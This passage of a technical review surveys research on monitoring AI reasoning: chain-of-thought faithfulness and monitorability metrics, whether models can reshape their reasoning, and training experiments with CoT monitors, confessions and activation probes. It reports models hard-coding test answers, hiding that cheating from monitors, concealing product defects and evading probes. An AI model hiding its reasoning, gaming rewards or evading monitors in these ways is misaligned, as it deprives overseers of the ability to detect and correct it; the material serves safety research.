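3. Measure how often the model can work out the clue alone, without any written reasoning.
4. Keep the runs in which the model got the problem right, since it must have used the clue.
5. Check whether the CoT mentions the clue or shows the steps needed to work it out.

One clue was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To use it, the model had to count the phrase's 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056.

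Moving away from multiple choice corrects a flaw in the older design, which counted lucky guesses as uses of the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of them, a rate of 25%. If 40 of those switches were lucky guesses, the model used the hint only 160 times, and the rate rises to 50 out of 160, or 31%. Anthropic tried to correct for guessing, but METR argues that the correction may not work in every case.

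METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. In 21,272 runs with clues the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the CoT plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps, and those may have been labeling errors. The three types of clue METR copied from Anthropic's test were trivial for every model. Anthropic's low rates are therefore what we would expect if models mostly leave out clues they can use without written reasoning.

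Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the definition used. For a clue that reads "7 + 8 × 2", METR imagines a CoT that attributes 8 times 2 to a dream, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. This CoT misstates where the numbers came from but shows all the arithmetic. METR's relaxed definition counts it as faithful, but a strict definition does not, because it requires the CoT to acknowledge the clue. By the strict definition, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

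METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge from the question, the CoT and the output whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did about as well on trivial clues, so a CoT can reveal that a model used a clue without mentioning the clue. Misbehavior in deployment is presumably much rarer than clue use was in this test. If one run in 100 involved misbehavior, a detector with these error rates would raise almost four false alarms for every correct one.

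Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers wrote an unnatural prompt to make the models use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This only appears to contradict the necessity argument, which depends on how much reasoning the misbehavior itself requires. Reading that the answer is C takes the same effort however hard the question is. METR's result therefore supports monitoring for elaborate misbehavior, such as a many-step sabotage plan, but gives much less assurance about simple shortcuts, such as the coding agent's lookup table.

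### Scoring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) turned the weaker standard into a set of 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each one, a monitor tries to predict some property of the model's behavior. The evaluations are of three types:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect the influence of that change.
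- **Process:** the problem has only a few valid solutions, such as a physics question that requires particular theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** the researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether code cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) defines the main metric, g-mean², as sensitivity (the share of positive cases the monitor flags) times specificity (the share of negative cases it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags 80 of 100 hard-coded programs and clears 90 of 100 that aren't hard-coded scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

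Intervention tests need a further adjustment because the model would have given some of the same answers without the hint. If a hint raises the frequency of answer B from 20% to 80%, that 60-point increase accounts for about three-quarters (60/80) of the B answers. A monitor shouldn't be expected to find the hint's influence in the other quarter.

OpenAI found that monitors reading a model's chain of thought did substantially better than monitors reading only its actions and outputs in almost every setting. Most of the frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, but monitorability varied by task and was very low on Scruples, which tests whether monitors can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

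Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". Asking the model afterward whether it had used the hint also helped the monitor, mostly because of what the model wrote in its new CoT. The model's direct answer, which is the built-in report addressed to people, helped less.

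In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. In Anthropic's earlier hint test, training on math and coding also made the model mention the hint more often at first, but the rate never exceeded 28% on one set of questions or 20% on another. Xiong and colleagues found that the gains depend on the training data. In two small models, math training raised monitorability, measured by g-mean², by an average of 0.11 in the first 300 steps, after which it fell by 0.04. Training on a mix of subjects raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09.

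Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the gains to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the reasoning. A model that repeats more of its prompt could easily score better on a hint test even if its answers depend no more on its CoT. An increase in g-mean² is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the CoT is more closely connected to the decision.

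A decrease can also mislead. OpenAI's original paper showed an apparent drop late in one training run, on a test where the prompt encouraged the model to give wrong answers deliberately. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise. By that stage, the model had mostly stopped responding to the encouragement but still got some questions wrong. Each question had only 30 samples with the encouragement and 30 without, so chance differences sometimes looked like an effect of the encouragement. The monitor then lost points for not flagging ordinary errors as deliberate.

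Their correction splits the samples for each question. One part determines whether the effect is large enough to include the question, and the other provides the score, so the same chance fluctuation can't affect both. After about step 600, too few questions remained under this rule to report any result. Anyone looking for drift faces this problem, because a model that misbehaves less provides fewer cases to test its reports on.

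A high score for a given monitor and property is direct evidence that the CoT is useful. A low score could mean that the CoT omits the information, that the monitor fails to recognize it, or that the behavior hardly occurs. OpenAI cautions that models may recognize the evaluations as tests, so the results may not carry over to misbehavior in ordinary use.

### Legibility and coverage

These evaluations need many samples and carefully designed tasks. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper check, in which a language model reads a CoT and grades it from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the user who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning that the user would need to reach the same output. Their instructions to the grader include examples about finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4:

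| CoT | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation in English, naming the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Only a statement that it must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

They graded only correct answers to difficult questions, because on easy questions the CoT may be a rationalization, and scores on wrong answers would partly reflect the model's limited ability. To check the grader, they encoded good CoTs or removed steps from them, and the scores fell as expected. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored 97–100% on legibility and 95–99% on coverage.

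The scores are close to the maximum, so they are most useful as a baseline. They should fall if a change in training makes a model switch languages or skip steps. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on the scores, since a model could learn to satisfy the grader without staying transparent.

A high coverage score shows that a reader can follow the text to the answer, but the model may have reached it another way. In the hint test, a model that copied the answer and then wrote out a correct textbook solution could get full marks. Even a contradiction doesn't necessarily lower the score. In one example, the model correctly derives 5, rejects it in favor of an invented "Newton's law of triangles", and then answers 5 anyway. The response gets 4 on both scales because it contains the reasoning needed for the answer. A low coverage score is more informative in one respect, since it means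 a reader would have to supply missing steps, whether or not the model had any reason to hide them.

### Whether a model can reshape its reasoning on request

All of these measures could mislead if a model changed its CoT when it detected a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test for one part of that ability, whether a model can change its CoT when instructed to. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the CoT, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score, called controllability, is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction.

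Across 13 reasoning models, chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models understood the instructions, since they often noted in the CoT that they were failing to comply and then continued to fail. Larger models had somewhat more control over their CoT, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced that control. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability slightly.

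OpenAI regards the low scores as reassuring, but cautions that following a formatting rule is only a stand-in for hiding a bad intention. Seven months later, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, gave a more specific reason for caution. Reasoning models tend to begin with the same stock phrases, while many of the instructions require a different style starting with the first word, so a model can fail because of how it habitually starts. Leaving out one incriminating sentence halfway through doesn't require an unusual opening, so a low score may understate what a model could do later in its reasoning. A high score would show that a model can alter the form of its reasoning, but not that it can mislead a monitor and still solve the task.

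Van Deventer and colleagues also compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models. If control over the CoT made monitoring harder in general, the two should be negatively correlated. On a test of whether monitors could identify physics theorems, the correlations were negative for instructions to omit a word (−0.55) or avoid the first person (−0.37). They were positive for all six instructions to add or restyle text (0.29 to 0.74). Other evaluations gave weak or mixed results. With only 12 models, and scores on the physics test clustered near the maximum, even the clearest patterns depend on small differences between models.

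## Training experiments on written reasoning and self-reports

Tests on finished models can find a mismatch between a model's reports and its behavior, but they can't show what caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to change the training and observe both the reports and the behavior. Most of these experiments give a small model a task with a known shortcut, so researchers can count how often the model takes the shortcut and how often its reasoning reveals that it did.

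### Penalizing reasoning that mentions cheating

Developers may score a chain of thought (CoT) directly to discourage cheating, clean up the text before users see it, or avoid leaving incriminating records. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) summarizes 2025 findings by Baker and colleagues, who made a CoT monitor part of the reward. Adding the monitor could improve task performance and suppress some unwanted behavior, but a model could also stop reasoning openly about the behavior while continuing it.

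Anwar and colleagues, whose theory of monitorability came up earlier, tested this in a coding environment inspired by one of Baker's and in two others:

| Environment | Task | What earns the task reward | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Write a short Python program | Passing two visible tests (a third is hidden) | Hard-code the two expected answers |
| BigMath | Solve a difficult math problem | A correct answer or any negative number | Give a negative number |
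| Lean4 | Translate a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs | Text that compiles | Write a trivial statement that compiles |

The researchers made two of the shortcuts easy to find. They fine-tuned the model on a small set of hard-coded programs before the MBPP runs, and they included a hint in the BigMath prompt that negative answers would earn more reward. The policies were 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Another Qwen2.5 model, the monitor, read the prompt and the CoT, but not the output, and judged whether the policy was cheating.

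They compared four reward mixtures. One used only the task reward, and another added a reward when the monitor detected no cheating. The other two combined both rewards with a third, given either for reasoning that made the model's output predictable or for reasoning that led the monitor to the correct verdict. The latter, called the "oracle" reward, needs a true label for every attempt. Developers usually don't have these labels, so it serves as a reference point.

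On MBPP, the monitor reward reduced hard-coding for about 400 steps. The model then went back to hard-coding, having learned to write reasoning that satisfied the monitor. On BigMath and Lean4, the monitor reward slowed the growth of cheating but didn't stop it, and the monitor's accuracy fell further than it did under the task reward alone.

The table gives exact figures from a repeat of the Lean4 experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each cell shows the average over the first 20 training batches, then the average over the last 20.

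| Reward | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Faithful translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 73.5% → 17.1% | 5.6% → 83.2% | 16.5% → 10.4% |
| Task and monitor | 68.0% → 1.9% | 5.6% → 97.6% | 16.5% → 0.6% |
| Task, monitor and predictability | 65.2% → 51.4% | 4.8% → 18.4% | 10.1% → 15.2% |

Monitor accuracy depends on how often the model cheats, so it is easy to misread. A monitor that approved everything would have been right 16.8% of the time at the end of the first run and 2.4% at the end of the second, and the real monitor did about as well. In the third run, approving everything would have been right 81.6% of the time, far above the real monitor's 51.4%. The clearest benefit of the predictability reward in this experiment was therefore that the model cheated much less, though the monitor still made many mistakes.

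A better-informed monitor can change the outcome, but not reliably. In another version of BigMath, the monitor was a Llama model whose instructions described the negative-answer shortcut. In two of three runs with the monitor reward, the model cheated little and solved far more problems than in runs without it. In the third, the model cheated on nearly every problem and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. The model could satisfy this reward by working honestly or by cheating undetected, and which it did varied between otherwise identical runs.

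### Misleading reasoning without a penalty

On BigMath and Lean4, the reasoning became misleading under the task reward alone. The model would write what looked like a real attempt, including correct intermediate steps, and then submit an answer that exploited the shortcut. The reward favored neither hiding the shortcut nor describing it, since putting a minus sign in front of a number takes no written reasoning. The model could therefore keep writing ordinary solutions that no longer determined its answers.

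Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found something similar when they trained Gemma models to repair buggy code, rewarding them for passing visible tests. The models' pass rate approached 100% on those tests but leveled off at about 32% on hidden ones, because they increasingly submitted lookup tables. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the table almost never appeared in the reasoning. In a second task, the model did arithmetic with a hint that was attributed to a Stanford professor and was right 75% of the time. The model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them.

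These results seem to conflict with those of Xiong and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning often made models easier to monitor. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference. Xiong and colleagues report that training on excessively hard tasks brought negligible gains, and the BigMath experiment kept only problems that a Llama model had solved less than 10% of the time. If honest reasoning rarely earns a reward and a shortcut always does, little in the training strengthens the link between the reasoning and the answer.

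A penalty on the output can also change the reasoning in two ways. Suppose developers penalize the coding agent whenever its end-of-task summary for the user mentions hard-coding, but never score the CoT. First, the same weights produce the summary and the CoT, so when the agent learns not to write about lookup tables in its summaries, the habit can spread to the CoT. Second, an agent that has just written "I'll return the three expected values" in its CoT is more likely to mention the lookup table in its summary and lose reward. Standard reinforcement learning applies one score to every token in the attempt, so the update also makes that CoT sentence less likely.

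Separate credit for the summary can close the second route, but closing the first would require different weights for the reasoning and the summary. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the experiments above, cites work by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the outputs made the reasoning less open, an effect that could carry over to tasks the model hadn't seen in training.

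### Fuller reasoning that is no more truthful

In their original experiments, Anwar and colleagues also graded the final models' reasoning for coverage, on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier.

| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and predictability | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

On MBPP, adding the monitor reward doubled the coverage score while the monitor became less accurate. Coverage was even more misleading on BigMath, where it was almost the same with the predictability reward (3.33) as without it (3.27), although only the model trained without the reward had learned to cheat and fool the monitor. Legibility didn't distinguish the models either, since it was at least 3.9 everywhere.

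Much of the increase on MBPP probably comes from the monitor's instructions, which were to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of cheating. Training to satisfy the monitor therefore encouraged the policy to write such a solution, whatever code it then submitted. The runs with the monitor reward also produced the longest responses. A developer who tracked only length, legibility and coverage would have concluded that the reasoning was improving.

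### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

The predictability reward is meant to make false reasoning costly without using labels for cheating. It estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, the quantity at the center of the earlier theory, as follows:

1. For one prompt, sample 16 attempts, each with its own CoT and output.
2. Take one output and compute its probability given the CoT that preceded it.
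3. Compute the probability of the same output after each of the 16 CoTs, and average them.
4. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the average.
5. Divide by the length of the output, multiply by a constant a and cap the result at b.

Suppose there are only four attempts, and a program has probability 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, and ln(0.8/0.25) is about 1.16. If the program is 50 tokens long and *a* = 20, the reward is about 0.47, just under the cap of 0.5 used for MBPP. If the program is equally likely after all four CoTs, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

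The policy itself supplies these probabilities, so the method needs no labels or second model. An admission of hard-coding followed by a lookup table can earn as much as an honest plan followed by honest code. But a generic description of a prime search earns little if the agent then submits a table that would have been just as likely after any other CoT. When this reward is combined with the monitor reward, an agent that hard-codes loses the monitor reward if it reveals the hard-coding and the predictability reward if it hides it. In the payoff example, the added reward increases c, the penalty for a false report.

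With this reward, the model unlearned hard-coding on MBPP and never began cheating on BigMath. On both tasks, the monitor became about as accurate as it was with the oracle reward. On Lean4, cheating fell substantially but didn't disappear. When the cap was too high, a smaller Qwen model often produced degenerate responses that were easy to predict but didn't contain even a hard-coded solution.

### Telling the model how it is scored

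A model might raise this reward by copying its answer into the CoT. Anwar and colleagues saw no such gaming in their main experiments, possibly because the models lacked information about how they were scored. To test this, they trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, under three prompts: an ordinary one, a "hint" prompt that described the evaluator as rewarding reasoning that made the answer predictable, and a "full" prompt that explained the estimator and how a model might exploit it.

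| Reward and prompt | Estimated information | CoTs with two or more copies of the answer | Openly tries to game the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, ordinary | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Predictability, hint | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Predictability, full | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Task, ordinary | 0.039 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Task, full | 0.041 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the model rarely gamed the reward and gained little when it did. Copying alone earns limited reward because the estimator compares attempts. If all 16 attempts give the same answer, that answer is likely after every CoT, and repeating it earns almost nothing. But the hint raised the share of CoTs with repeated copying from 4% to 55%, and raised the information estimate by about a quarter. The low rates of open gaming are weaker evidence than they look, because they count only cases where a judge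 could see the intention in the model's text. Coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52 with the hint but stayed at 3.81 with the full explanation.

A more serious weakness is that the policy's own probabilities determine the reward, so reasoning that only the policy can interpret may score well. Anwar and colleagues tested this in another experiment by giving models simple equations and rewarding them for answering correctly when the monitor predicted they would fail. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned to leave out steps, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%.

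Adding the predictability reward led to different outcomes in five runs of the small model. In one run, the model stopped writing misleading text for the monitor, wrote out its steps and solved nearly every problem. In three others, it partly misled the monitor. In the last, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't follow and failed at the task, yet this run had by far the highest information estimate. A rising estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that people can read the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues suggest computing the probabilities with a different model, whose predictions wouldn't benefit from a private code, but they didn't test this.

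### Repairing reasoning after the damage

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues turned the predictability reward into a separate training stage for models whose reasoning had already become less informative. This stage uses no task reward, monitor or labels. Unlike the earlier method, it caps the scores of the most informative CoTs in each group, so the updates concentrate on the rest. It also limits how far training can change the outputs that follow a given CoT, which discourages the model from giving old phrases new private meanings. In a form of separate credit, the predictability reward adjusts only the reasoning tokens and the limit adjusts only the output tokens.

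One of the models to be repaired was a Qwen model that had learned to hard-code on MBPP while evading a monitor. The results were:

| Training | Hard-coded | Passes all tests | Hard-coding caught | False alarms | Average CoT length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 |
| Without the limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 |
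| Reward for length only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 |

The full method reduced undetected hard-coding from about 85 in every 100 submissions to about 17. Most of the reduction came from the model hard-coding less often, as the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cases. The length reward produced CoTs of almost the same length, but the monitor caught far less hard-coding in them, so longer text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

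Anwar and colleagues then combined reasoning from one version of the model with code from the other. The repaired model passed more tests mainly because it wrote different reasoning. Given that reasoning, the old model also wrote correct code. They call this change replacement, and use revelation for cases where the model behaves as before but describes its behavior openly. Both seem to have occurred. The old model often described a general solution and then submitted hard-coded answers, while the repaired one more often described the program it wrote.

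In a second case, no one had put reward pressure on the reasoning. Using a method from Haskins and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on synthetic documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. The documents also described a CoT monitor and the threat of shutdown if the monitor detected concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, but the model's reasoning became less open. Repair reduced the model's denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect. A monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before repair.

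The third case was a model trained to write shorter reasoning. On GPQA, repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, measured by legibility and coverage, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, it recovered only 24%. A simple reward for length was competitive with repair here, which makes sense when the damage consists of missing steps.

The method also helped with undamaged models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicted from partial reasoning whether a model's response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning had become shorter. A probe on the model's activations improved from 71.4% to 80.2%, so training the built-in signal also made a bolt-on signal more informative. It is unknown how well these gains would survive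 further training for other goals.

### Rewarding a correct prediction, or changing the update

Rewarding the policy whenever a monitor reaches the right verdict seems more direct, and the oracle reward did this successfully. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites an earlier study, *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025), that found only limited and inconsistent gains from this kind of reward. This may be because a right-or-wrong score gives the policy little information about how to change its text.

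In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to a question that a model answers. A second model reads the first model's chain of thought and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the prediction is right, and training favors the rewritten version. This method allows the model to keep deferring to professors, as long as its reasoning shows when it does so and doesn't describe an influence that wasn't there.

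This raised a monitor's score by 35 points on questions with cues, and rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The gain was only 2 points when the second model had to predict answers to more varied questions. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. The model seems to have learned to report particular kinds of influence more than influence in general.

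Combining accuracy and faithfulness in a single reward can fail. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes an attempt with models that process images and text. Faithfulness had often declined when the researchers rewarded only accuracy, so they gave credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. Training then collapsed, with the models relying on shortcuts instead of learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

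Jia and colleagues changed how the reward updates the model's weights, but not the reward itself. In ordinary training, an update can strengthen a direct link from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the CoT. One of their methods, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the CoT contribute directly to the weight update. Another stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the algorithm computes the update, so information from the prompt can reach the answer only through the CoT.

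Both methods made models much more likely to write the lookup table in their reasoning during code repair. They didn't reduce the use of lookup tables, but they gave a monitor more to detect. A gentler version, which blocked only the learning signal along the direct link, failed on this task.

CoT Gradient also made a model more likely to mention cues it hadn't seen in training. Jia and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary math problems, then added wrong hints during testing. The model followed the hints about as often as one trained the standard way, but when it did, it mentioned them in its reasoning about 90% of the time. The standard model mentioned hints less often as training went on. Without hints, the two models were equally accurate. This is some of the better evidence that training can make a model's reasoning more open without a list of behaviors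 to disclose.

### Confessions and separate credit

A developer can also leave the reasoning alone and ask for a report afterward. OpenAI did this in 2025 with a method it called confessions, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) outlines. The model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. Training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model did on the task. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehavior.

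To see why the separation matters, suppose the coding agent has hard-coded its solution, and an honest confession earns 1 point while a false one earns 0.

| Report after hard-coding | One combined reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1.0 for the code, 1 for the confession |
| Denies it | 1.0 | 1.0 for the code, 0 for the confession |

Under the combined reward, the agent loses 0.7 by telling the truth. With separate credit, its code earns the same reward whatever it confesses, and only the honesty score affects the confession. The agent therefore can't protect its task reward by lying. However, admitting to hard-coding doesn't directly discourage hard-coding, because the code keeps its full reward.

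Separate credit can't correct honest mistakes. An agent that fits a formula to the visible tests may believe it has solved the problem, and will then sincerely report that it has. The scorer can make the same mistake, and training will then favor confessions that match the scorer's beliefs, as with the human simulator in the earlier thought experiment.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested how far training a model to admit errors generalizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a false answer, and in all of them it told the truth when asked whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a goal it was instructed to keep confidential, such as booking only one airline's flights despite the cost.

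When questioned directly, the original model never admitted to having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it made false admissions at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. It disclosed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. The fine-tuning changed the model's reports without significantly changing how often it achieved the secret goal or evaded a separate monitor.

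However, the secret goal was written in the prompt, so the model could answer by reading its instructions. It admitted to the goal whether or not it had achieved it, so the experiment tested how well the model reports its instructions more than how well it reports its actions. The model might find it harder to identify a goal it acquired in training. Questioning worked best when it began with multiple choice. More open questions led to more denials, and questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden goals.

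Confessions and this fine-tuning both adjust the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so training for honesty could affect performance. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its main task. Training the adapter can't change the model's behavior on that task. But if developers later retrain the main model, the adapter's reports may become outdated, as a frozen probe's readings can.

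## Training experiments on probes

Unlike a chain of thought, a probe has its own weights, so developers can leave it out of training, use its score in the reward, or pass gradients through it. These three training paths, described earlier, lead to very different results in experiments.

### From labeled activations to an alarm

To build a linear probe, a developer runs the model on examples with known labels and records the activations at one layer. A fitting method such as logistic regression then finds the direction that best separates the two classes. The developer picks a threshold, and the probe flags any input that scores above it.

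Suppose the coding agent's activations had only two numbers, typically (3, 1) for hard-coded submissions and (1, 2) for honest ones. A probe with weights (2, −1) gives hard-coded submissions a score of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and honest ones 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. Real scores vary and overlap, so the developer has to trade missed cases against false alarms. With 200 new submissions of each kind, the results might be:

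| Threshold | Hard-coded submissions flagged | Honest submissions flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 (90%) | 10 | 5% |
| 3 | 140 (70%) | 2 | 1% |

If the agent makes 10,000 honest submissions a day, the lower threshold causes about 500 false alarms and the higher one about 100. Companies are already building probes for this kind of cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and probes that detect the signal in real time.

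### How an unused probe goes stale

A policy gets no reward for evading a probe that training never uses, but later training can still change the activations. Suppose hard-coded submissions now produce activations of (2, 3) and honest ones produce (1, 1). The old probe scores both at 1 and can't separate them, although a new probe with weights (1, 1) would score them at 5 and 2.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often updating a model makes probes trained on it less effective. Duan trained probes on two open models, updated the models in up to twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes, for 2,520 comparisons in all. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights did so in 43% of cases, or 54% when the underlying model was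 also quantized.

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a drop of that size in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals. Even a small drop in AUROC can matter. For probes that detected high-stakes situations, the median drop was only 0.014, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of cases they caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

The refusal probes still worked well after safety fine-tuning, so training a behavior doesn't necessarily break the probe for it. But this may not hold generally. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that quantization did little harm, but reports that standard probes on the same refusal dataset clearly degraded after refusal training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), however, found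 that probes could still work after distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning.

Developers can often repair a stale probe without new labels. They run the old and new models on the same prompts, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. This realignment repaired all 111 stale probes that Duan tried it on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports success in all nine of its cases, and concludes that anyone monitoring a model still in training needs a procedure for recalibrating probes. It adds that realignment only restores access to what the model represents, which may not be the right information.

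### Training against a toxicity probe

Training can also teach a model to evade a probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* compared two ways of using probes to train Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, to reply less toxically to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labeled 500 replies per probe, and each probe learned to predict those labels from the model's average activations at layer 20.

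The first method was supervised fine-tuning on the toxic comments, as might happen when a model trains on unfiltered internet text. The researchers added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the ordinary text-prediction loss. The probe stayed frozen, but gradients passed through it to the model.

The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the probe selected the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. In a comparison run, the text classifier selected the pairs instead.

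The researchers tried three safeguards to keep toxicity detectable. They trained against ten probes instead of one, kept two probes out of training, and fitted two new probes afterward. The last three columns give AUROC:

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
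| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model's replies were toxic 22–23% of the time. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised this to 38%, or to 35% with the probe penalty, a difference of only three replies on the 100 test prompts. DPO reduced toxicity much more.

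In the fine-tuning run with one probe, that probe had an AUROC of 0.942, but a retrained probe reached 0.973. The researchers conclude that the model still represented toxicity in a way a linear probe could read, but along a slightly different direction.

They also suspect that training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies together. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so such a change wouldn't affect it, but it would affect an alarm with a fixed threshold. If every score in the two-number example fell by 4, hard-coded submissions would score 1, and an alarm with a threshold of 2 would miss them until the threshold was reset.

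DPO gives the model less opportunity to evade the probe. The probe selects the pairs before training, and after that the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each reply. The model can't reduce this loss just by moving its activations across the probe's boundary.

That doesn't explain why toxicity was easier to detect after DPO with probes than after DPO with the text classifier, since neither run passed gradients through a probe. The researchers hypothesize that learning to distinguish replies by their probe scores makes the model more likely to keep the features the probe uses. This is plausible, but they ran each experiment only once. The retrained probes' AUROC of 0.770 in the classifier run is also odd, because the held-out probes scored 0.866 on the same model. Some linear direction must therefore have worked better than the ones retraining found, so the low figure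 may be due more to how the new probes were fitted than to lost information.

An ensemble of ten probes gave higher AUROC than a single probe after DPO but brought no clear benefit in fine-tuning. The researchers consider such ensembles largely unnecessary when developers can retrain a probe.

### Updating the probe during training

Nanda worried that training against a regularly refreshed probe would push the model to stop representing the property in any form a probe could read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared frozen probes with probes updated after every training step. Gradients passed through the probes in both cases, and another loss term discouraged changes on ordinary instructions.

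For harmfulness, the researchers used a Mistral model that had no safeguards and a Llama model whose refusal behavior had been removed. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests, and their average harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the models' activations to the safe side of the probes' boundary, but the harmful behavior remained. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially.

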